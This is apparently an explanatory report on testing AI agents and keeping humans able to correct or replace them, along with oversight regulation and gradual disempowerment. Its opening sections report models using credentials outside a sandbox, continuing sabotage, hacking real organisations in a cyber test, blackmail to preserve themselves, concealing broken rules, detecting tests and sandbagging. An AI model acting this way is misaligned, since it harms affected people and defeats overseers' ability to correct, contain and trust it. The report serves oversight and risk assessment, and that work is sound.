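Developers now publish some of their own test results in *system cards*, long documents that accompany new models. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of the tests behind that rating. Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary work.

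Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether several Claude models would sabotage AI research. It found no case of a model starting to do so unprompted. In a second test, sabotage was already under way when the model took over. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The second test is more relevant to a buyer whose agents take over unfinished work from other agents.

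The institute's own security tests caused problems outside the test environment in July 2026. The institute had asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 attempts made by the seven models tested.

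Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after these and other incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 therefore has a higher risk rating than some less capable models had before the incidents, even though it did far better than Mythos 5 in the sandbox test.

### Teams of agents

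A company might test a single agent and then put a team of them to work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine running on the same model, in which one agent managed the project and eight wrote code. One task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

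The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of the 100 had sepsis, no program could meet both goals. The experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

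With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. The pattern didn't hold in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

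Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, and less likely to fix harm to patients when they noticed it. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap, though the evidence for the same cause was weaker in the news task. A team could fail at a goal in its instructions while each agent kept to its assigned part, which is normally what a manager wants.

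Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system that could change any part of it. The study covered only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may respond differently. A buyer should still test the whole team, because a good result for one agent, or for the same team on another task, may not carry over.

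### Whether contrived scenarios count

Critics object that researchers build these situations to produce bad behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, they gave the agent a damaging secret, an urgent deadline and few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 said the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself and took extreme actions only when a scenario left it no ethical option. A model may also treat such a scenario as a story and assume the secret is there to be used. Anthropic said it had not seen this kind of behaviour in real deployments. Agents can accept correction readily in ordinary work, as the one running Anthropic's office shop did when an employee told it that it could not hire anyone.

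These points are good reasons not to read 96% as a forecast. The tests still have value, because a scenario that is unlikely for one agent can occur somewhere among millions of them. The incident in Britain also weakens the objection because it affected real people, although the hacking task and the missing safeguards were far from normal office conditions.

A related defence is that models misbehave to complete their task, not to pursue a secret aim. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules and then concealed it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic is fairly confident the model was trying to solve the user's task by unwanted means. This is evidence against a hidden goal, but it offers little reassurance about correction, because the parcel agent also blocks its switch to complete its assigned task.

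The scenarios are most useful to a buyer as a list of conditions to avoid, such as conflicting instructions, orders to reach a goal at any cost, and access to private messages that the job doesn't require. The buyer can then test the agent more realistically by giving it the permissions and instructions it will have at work, then telling it to stop halfway through a task or changing its goal. Even if the agent accepts correction in all 100 trials, the buyer can be 95% confident only that it refuses less than about 3% of the time, so an agent that people correct 1,000 times a year could still refuse about 30 times.

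### Models that suspect a test

Tests may also make models look better than they are. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real, the model made the threat in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded the scenario was a test. Since the model reached these conclusions itself, the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Chupilkin's experiment on war decisions avoids this problem because he chose which prompts mentioned a test. The models were still much less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned one.

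Newer models more often treat a situation as a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company reported how often this happened but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour.

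Without that estimate, test results could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, its misbehaviour rate in testing is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If it also classifies 10% of real situations as tests, its rate in real use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%. A new version that differed only in correctly classifying 99% of tests would have a rate of about 1.1% in testing but would be no safer in real use.

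Anthropic's figures suggest that Mythos 5.2's greater suspicion does not fully explain why it did well in the sandbox test. Test awareness affected choices about equally often in Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, at 36% and 35%, yet Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in 3.3% of the sandbox tasks and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured awareness in different transcripts.

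A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warned a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognize that they are being tested more often than the company believes.

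Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, argues that if models often know about an audit and can hide their aims, even a badly misaligned model should be expected to pass. It recommends measuring how good a model is at evading detection before deciding how much to trust the audit. Apollo Research (2026) adds that the problem becomes harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models are likely to be better at concealing their awareness.

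A buyer should therefore give a bad result more weight than a good one, especially if the model misbehaved while it suspected a test. The developer may be able to supply separate misbehavior rates for runs with and without signs of such suspicion, and records of how often the model refused or evaded correction in real use. In the buyer's own trials, realistic data and tool responses help, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. The most informative trial takes place during normal operations, with the agent doing real but reversible work and staff sometimes correcting it without notice.

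## Keeping people able to overrule and replace the machine

Even a system that accepts every correction will keep making a mistake until somebody notices and steps in. That person has to learn of the problem while there is still time to act, understand it well enough to judge, and have the authority to overrule the machine. They also need another way to get the work done, and they must not suffer for using it. An organisation can test each of these conditions before it needs them:

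| What an overrule needs | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Notice | Plant a harmless fault and time how long it takes to reach a named person |
| Time | Compare how long staff need to judge a case with how long they have before the action takes effect |
| Understanding | Mix in cases with known answers, including some the machine got wrong, and count how many errors reviewers catch |
| Authority | In a drill, ask the most junior person on the night shift to stop the system without phoning anyone |
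| A working alternative | Run a shift without the machine and measure how much work gets done |
| No penalty | Compare the ratings and pay of staff who often overrule the machine with those of staff who rarely do |

The test of understanding needs planted errors because approval rates are ambiguous. If reviewers approve 99.5% of decisions, the machine may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and recording how many the screeners spot.

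### What automation does to its supervisors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the hardest ones, including taking over when the machine fails. But operators who seldom run a process by hand lose the skill. They are also poor at spotting rare faults, since even motivated people can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

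Later experiments measured *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 1999 on students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the important events, while those with an aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events the aid missed.

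Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Warning people about the problem may not be enough either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received a language model's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

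There is also some evidence of lost skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But a loss of that size within months would matter for any organisation that counts on its staff to take over from a machine.

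### When human review helps

Adding a person does not reliably improve a machine's decisions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen results where the AI alone did better.

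People can correct a machine well when they have information that it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores reports of child neglect and abuse to help staff decide which ones to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the callers and could look up the family's records, so they could judge a report without relying on the score.

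A machine can also show people where to look. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored one group's mammograms for risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest scans while one read most of the others. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Results published in 2025 showed that the AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected with 44% fewer readings, and almost no rise in false alarms. Follow-up results in 2026 found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. It is still strong evidence for concentrating human attention on the riskiest cases.

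Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that laws can assume the benefits of human oversight. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't supervise algorithms in the way the policies require. A human reviewer can then make a faulty system look acceptable and take the blame when it fails. Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, but it would also slow down useful systems, and private firms have no obvious equivalent of the public review.

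### Choosing which decisions to review

Suppose an insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 200 wrong. Staff can review 500 of them, and they recognise 60% of the errors they see. If they pick claims at random, the 500 will contain about 10 errors, and they will find 6. If they can instead pick 500 claims that contain half of the errors, they will find 60.

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Suppose they wrongly reverse 2% of the correct decisions they see:

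| Claims reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions wrongly reversed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Random 5% | 6 | 10 | 204 |
| 5% containing half the errors | 60 | 8 | 148 |
| All | 120 | 196 | 276 |

Reviewing every claim does the most harm here because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, which gives reviewers many more chances to reverse a correct decision. It is also expensive. At three minutes a claim, 500 reviews a day take 25 hours, which three people can roughly manage, while 10,000 take 500 hours and need more than 60 people. The insurer could reduce wrongful reversals by having a second person confirm each reversal.

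Concentrating the errors may also make reviewers more alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

The insurer could select claims that are unusually large, that differ from the training data, or on which two separate models disagree. It could also select claims on which the system has low confidence, but this misses errors that the system makes confidently. The insurer should therefore also review a random sample of the remaining claims. If about 1% of those claims are wrong, reviewers checking 100 a day would find around 20 errors a month. That is a small number, but a sudden rise would reveal a problem that the selection method had missed.

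### From approving every act to an emergency stop

Review after the fact suits insurance claims because the insurer can usually pay a wrongly refused claim later. Other decisions need a check beforehand, or a way to interrupt the machine:

| Form of control | Speed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every act | As slow as the reviewer | High, and grows with every decision | Reviewers approve without looking |
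| Approval above a threshold | Fast for small acts, slow for large ones | Moderate | Many small acts add up to a large one |
| Sampling afterwards | Does not slow the machine | Low to moderate | The harm is already done, or the sample misses it |
| Emergency stop | Does not slow the machine until someone uses it | Low in normal operation, potentially high when used | Someone uses it too late, or stopping causes harm |

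An approval threshold needs careful wording. If a purchasing agent needs approval only for payments above $10,000, it can send the same supplier three payments of $9,000 without approval. A learned system rewarded for finishing quickly could discover this by itself, since payments that need approval take longer. The limit should therefore also cover the total paid to each supplier over a period such as a week.

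Most organisations will need several of these controls at once. The insurer could require a person to approve any refusal of an urgent operation, review a sample of the system's ordinary decisions, and stop the system if the error rate in that sample doubles.

### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop is useful only if the stopped state is safe. Stopping a train is usually safe, but a power grid has to keep running. Suppose a trading system is buying $50 million of shares and will then sell $50 million of futures to protect against a fall in prices. If somebody stops it between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without the protection, and a 2% fall costs it $1 million. A kill switch that cancelled all the firm's orders would not remove that risk. The stop procedure has to specify who completes or reverses unfinished work.

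Handing control to people who are out of practice can be as dangerous as stopping. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew put it into a stall and did not recover. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had not trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

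Rehearsals should cover judgement as well as manual control. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-eye skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble recognising instrument failures or tracking the aircraft's position without a map display.

A rehearsal also measures how much work the fallback can handle. If the insurer has 25 people who can still decide claims, and each claim takes 12 minutes, they can decide 1,000 in an eight-hour day, a tenth of the normal load. The insurer therefore has to choose in advance which claims come first. It also has to rehearse the switch to the fallback, because an improvised fix can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

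Some organisations may need a replacement from outside. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare machines. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has allowed since 2022. She was discussing cyberattacks, but the same arrangements would help a bank that had to switch off a faulty decision system.

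### The Financial Stability Board's practices

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published 12 voluntary practices for using AI, which firms can adapt to their size and risks. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB lists loss of staff skills among the dangers. It also describes a test at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

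The June consultation draft, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives the most detail on how to supervise agents. It suggests that firms:

- give each agent its own identifier and only the permissions that its task requires;
- define which actions it may never take and which need a person's approval;
- require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value;
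- keep agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person carries out the payment;
- record the agent's important intermediate steps, including the data and tools it used.

The draft also tells firms to check the supervisors. People who accept all of an agent's recommendations may be approving them without proper review, while constant overrides may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The draft recommends that staff who did not design a system monitor it after release. The kill switch it describes can shut a system down completely or, where a sudden stop would be dangerous, hand its work back to people in stages.

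The final version is stricter about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more closely. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A firm should therefore reconsider an agent's approval limits whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

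These practices are compatible with Breeden's remark that having a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. The FSB's draft also calls real-time human monitoring of agents impractical as their use grows, and notes that one agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal. If a bank ran 1,000 agents that each took 200 steps a day, and a person spent 30 seconds approving each step, the bank would need more than 200 full-time approvers, few of whom would stay attentive all day.

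Approval triggers reduce that work, but someone has to decide which steps are risky before seeing what the agent does. According to the draft, other AI systems may have to do some of the monitoring, while people remain accountable. An AI monitor can read every step, but it may miss the same mistakes as the agent if both run on the same model. Firms can test the monitor by planting errors, as they would with a human reviewer.

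### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse a decision, and halt the system "in a safe state". The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

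At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could be especially serious in those areas.

The two articles cover understanding and authority well, but they do not specify how much time a reviewer must have, require a rehearsed fallback, or protect staff who overrule the system, as the EU's platform-work law does. A separate article on robustness mentions backup plans as one option. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Qazi and colleagues' experiment supports a related criticism, because doctors taught to check AI output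 still did worse when it was wrong. An employer that gives each reviewer 400 cases a day can cause the same problem however well the provider designed the screen.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including credit scoring, employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
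| Safety components of products covered by certain EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A lender that installs a scoring system before December 2027 can therefore avoid the duties until it significantly changes the design. Somebody will have to decide whether retraining the model every month counts as a significant change.

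The amended law also narrows what counts as a safety component. Its preamble excludes software intended only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient, and the provider defines the software's purpose. A tool sold only to cut a power network's running costs could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and its high-risk list does not include share trading.

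### Cutting off an agent's money

Regulators could also restrain agents without needing access to their software or their owners' offices. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton proposes using the payment system. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments division but was writing in a personal capacity. Denton argues that an agent running on cloud servers in several countries may have no single off switch, but if it depends on banks and card networks to buy things, cutting off its access to them would work as a kill switch.

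Authorities could require owners to register any digital wallet that an AI agent controls. They could also cap how much the wallet can spend, flag unusual payments for a person to examine, and prepare emergency powers to block agents. Banks already monitor and block payments to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. A block can be reversed, so blocking an agent by mistake may do less lasting harm than deleting a system by mistake.

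An agent could use cryptocurrency to avoid banks. Denton replies that most hiring and purchasing still goes through the regulated system, and that authorities can watch the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. This reply is weaker if agents can buy what they need, such as computing time, directly with cryptocurrency.

A more basic limitation is that many harmful acts involve no payment. An agent can delete a bank's files, send a flood of share orders or misroute electricity without buying anything. Models in the British security tests affected real organisations by hacking. Denton's claim that agents without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale is therefore too strong.

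If an agent pays with its owner's ordinary card, the bank may also be unable to tell which of them made the purchase. Blocking both could leave the owner unable to buy food. A general block on agents during a financial crisis could stop firms from making payments they owe, unless people were ready to make them by hand.

Spending caps would be useful long before an emergency, but they too depend on the threshold chosen. Denton recounts how a Washington Post journalist's OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a delivery fee and a tip, without asking for the required confirmation. A bank's cap of $100 would have let the purchase through. A rule requiring the owner to confirm every purchase from a new shop might have stopped it, if the bank enforced the rule instead of leaving it to the agent.

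## Handing whole sectors to machines

A bank that switches off a faulty decision system can rely on its own staff for a while, and customers it can't serve may go to another bank. Neither option helps much if every bank uses similar systems and few people still know how to do the work. People could then lose influence over a whole sector even though each system did what its owner wanted and would have stopped on request.

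Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to a whole society. They use the term to mean a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden seizure of power by machines.

### Why institutions need people, and what happens if they don't

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that firms and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the US, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. People can also steer institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence may matter more, and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

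| What institutions need from people | Influence this gives people | How machines could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Workers can strike or leave | Employers can replace them with software |
| Spending | Firms that ignore customers lose sales | Households without wages buy less |
| Taxes | Governments gain when citizens earn more | Revenue comes mainly from the profits of automated firms |
| Military and civil service | Soldiers and officials can refuse orders | Machines carry out the orders |

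Earlier inventions automated narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI may compete with people at nearly every mental task, which would leave them fewer jobs to move to. This could change a government's financial interests. Suppose it raises £60 of every £100 of revenue by taxing wages and £40 by taxing profits. If a law cuts wages by 10% and raises profits by 10%, the government loses £6 and gains £4, a net loss of £2. If wages supply only £20 and profits £80, it loses £2 and gains £8 from the same law, a net gain of £6.

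Competition then puts firms that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. Suppose that firms whose staff review every machine decision grow by 4% a year, while firms that skip the review grow by 10%. If the firms without review start with 10% of the market, they have 25% after 20 years and 51% after 40, even if no firm changes its policy. Taxes and labour law can add to the pressure, because an employer pays social contributions and a minimum wage for a person but not for a program.

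Finally, automation could weaken the institutions able to reverse it. Automated companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a government that depended on their taxes would lose revenue by restricting them. Firms would also stop training people for jobs they expected to automate. If careers last 40 years, about half of an industry's experienced staff will have retired 20 years after it stops recruiting.

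In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off but have less and less say in how the economy uses its resources. In the more extreme one, people can't compete with machines for land and energy and struggle to meet basic needs. The paper states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

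The first step is open to doubt. Most pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. Oil states provide a rough test, since their governments can raise money without relying much on taxes on people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found, using data from 113 countries, that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and still is one. These examples don't settle the question, because even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police and officials.

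The argument also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while firms still needed people for some essential tasks, those people could keep considerable bargaining power. But rising wages would not prove that this had happened, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

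### Christiano's earlier version

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described a related failure. He argued that machine learning makes it easier to "get what we can measure". Trial and error works well when a computer can score each attempt, so powerful systems will pursue measurable goals much better than vague ones. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. A company can raise its profits by making better products or by manipulating its customers.

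This is Goodhart's law applied to a society. Christiano expected people to respond with better measures and new rules, which would work for a time. But the systems would keep getting better at satisfying each new measure, and people would increasingly rely on similar systems for information about how things were going. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

In his second story, training produces some systems that seek influence because doing so earned good scores. Many of them might then fail at the same time during a war or a natural disaster.

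Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds even if the measures are good and the machines don't seek influence. If a factory owner could state exactly what she wanted and her machines did exactly that, her former workers would still lose the power to strike. The later paper also explains why people might be unable to repair a bad measure even after noticing it, since by then they would have less work, spending and tax to withhold. It covers governments and culture as well as companies, and describes how losing influence in one area can make it harder to resist losing it in another.

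### Hall's case that delegation is an old problem

In his November 2026 speech, Hall used three case studies to argue that neither delegation nor the risk of a misaligned agent is new. Legal 500 reports that he did not call for new regulations but stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and said firms should make sure that AI agents comply with current rules. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall also warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers.

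Hall described financial markets as an obvious testing ground for AI alignment, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*. Traders already have to balance profit against the public good, and regulators could apply their existing rules for human traders to AI agents.

The collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995 supports his position. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had lost £827 million, and he could hide the losses because he also ran the office that recorded his trades. The remedy is to give those jobs to different people, and a bank can do the same with software by having a separate system from another supplier check the records.

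It doesn't matter much that software can't go to prison. Companies can't either, so the law penalises the company itself and, in some cases, its managers. Four British regulators took the same approach to personal AI agents in October 2026, saying that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

Hall's remedies require that somebody can observe the agent, judge its conduct and penalise whoever is responsible. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the same economic theory and law of agency but argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

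Economists have had a similar dispute about Christiano's scenario. Robin Hanson objected that research on delegation gives little reason to expect more capable agents to do their principals such harm. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* notes that this research usually assumes enforceable contracts and rarely considers principals much less capable than their agents.

Finance currently meets Hall's assumption fairly well because its supervisors and courts are run by people outside the firms. His argument is therefore strongest for a single sector in a society that otherwise still depends on human work. It is weaker if supervisors and courts come to rely on the same models as the banks. It also helps little when every agent follows the rules, as the depositors' agents did in the bank-run example, because there is no misconduct to address.

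### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method is much faster than reorganising work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs, which took about 40 years. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

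Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. Besides requiring human approval for each action, engineers can use audits, restricted permissions and fail-safes. More and more jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Firms have a commercial reason to keep control because a system that makes costly errors is a bad investment. Waymo, a cautious developer of driverless cars, expanded, while Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Cruise's owner later closed the robotaxi business. Narayanan and Kapoor take gradual social harms very seriously but consider them unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

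British finance fits their view of adoption so far. Most firms in the 2026 survey had AI agents, but few expected to let them execute trades or initiate payments. In February 2026, however, firms told the Bank of England that keeping a human in the loop was becoming difficult as AI entered core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*).

Slow adoption gives people time to notice a problem, but doesn't prevent one. In the earlier example, firms without human review took 40 years to win half the market. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the direction of change, so it would apply even at that speed.

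The commercial argument is a more direct reply, but it assumes that firms bear the losses from their own mistakes. Suppose an accident costs a firm without review half its business. Firms that keep the review gain ground only if more than about 11% of the firms without it have such an accident each year. If customers and other companies bear half of the damage, the threshold rises to about 22%. Herding and tacit collusion are even harder to deter through commercial losses, since most of the damage falls on others. Strict liability could return some of that cost to the firms, but only if a court could trace the harm to them.

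### Owners, voters and courts

Machines can't vote or legally own shares. Shareholders can replace a company's directors, voters can replace a government, and courts can order a company or government to stop what it is doing. Even if wages fell to zero, voters could tax automated companies and share out the money. On this view, people could stay in control even if they lost their jobs, because the machines' income would legally belong to people or their governments.

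This is a strong objection to the idea that disempowerment is inevitable. But a legal right is useful only if its holders know when to use it and can accept the consequences. Christiano imagined investors in very profitable companies who try to use their profits to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. And a parliament may have the right to ban a system even though switching it off would do too much damage.

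A court would hesitate much longer to halt machine decisions across a whole sector than at one company, even with the same authority to do both. Suppose ten insurers each decide 10,000 claims a day by machine and keep enough staff to decide 1,000 by hand. If a court orders one of them to stop using machines, the other nine can take over its remaining 9,000 claims by increasing their work by 10%. If it orders all ten to stop, staff can decide 10,000 of the 100,000 daily claims and the rest have to wait.

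On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano described an extreme case in which people had delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose going back, and the system could stop anyone who tried. The last claim, unlike the insurance example, assumes that the machines would resist.

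A sector can return to human control if it still has people with the skills to run it. Washington's Metro had kept drivers on board its trains, so it was able to drive them manually for 15 years after the 2009 collision.

### What a regulator could measure

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence, Business Quarter reports. Regulators would need to know how far a sector had moved and whether it could still go back. Four measures would help:

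| Measure | What to record | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made without review | The share by number and by value | A two-second approval counts as a review |
| Time needed to return to human operation | How soon staff can do the essential work, and how much of it | A drill at one firm assumes that other firms can help |
| Independent suppliers | Who provides the underlying models, computing and data | Several sellers may use the same model |
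| Who can change the objective | The people and companies able to do it, and how long it takes | A firm may have the right but not the skill |

The share of decisions made without review depends heavily on whether a regulator counts the decisions or the money involved. If a bank's software approves a million card payments of £30 a day and its staff review 100 business loans of £5 million, 99.99% of decisions have no review, but they account for only about 6% of the money. The British surveys don't provide either figure, because they don't count decisions. A regulator should also record how long reviews take and how often they change the outcome, or firms could improve the figure by having staff approve everything.

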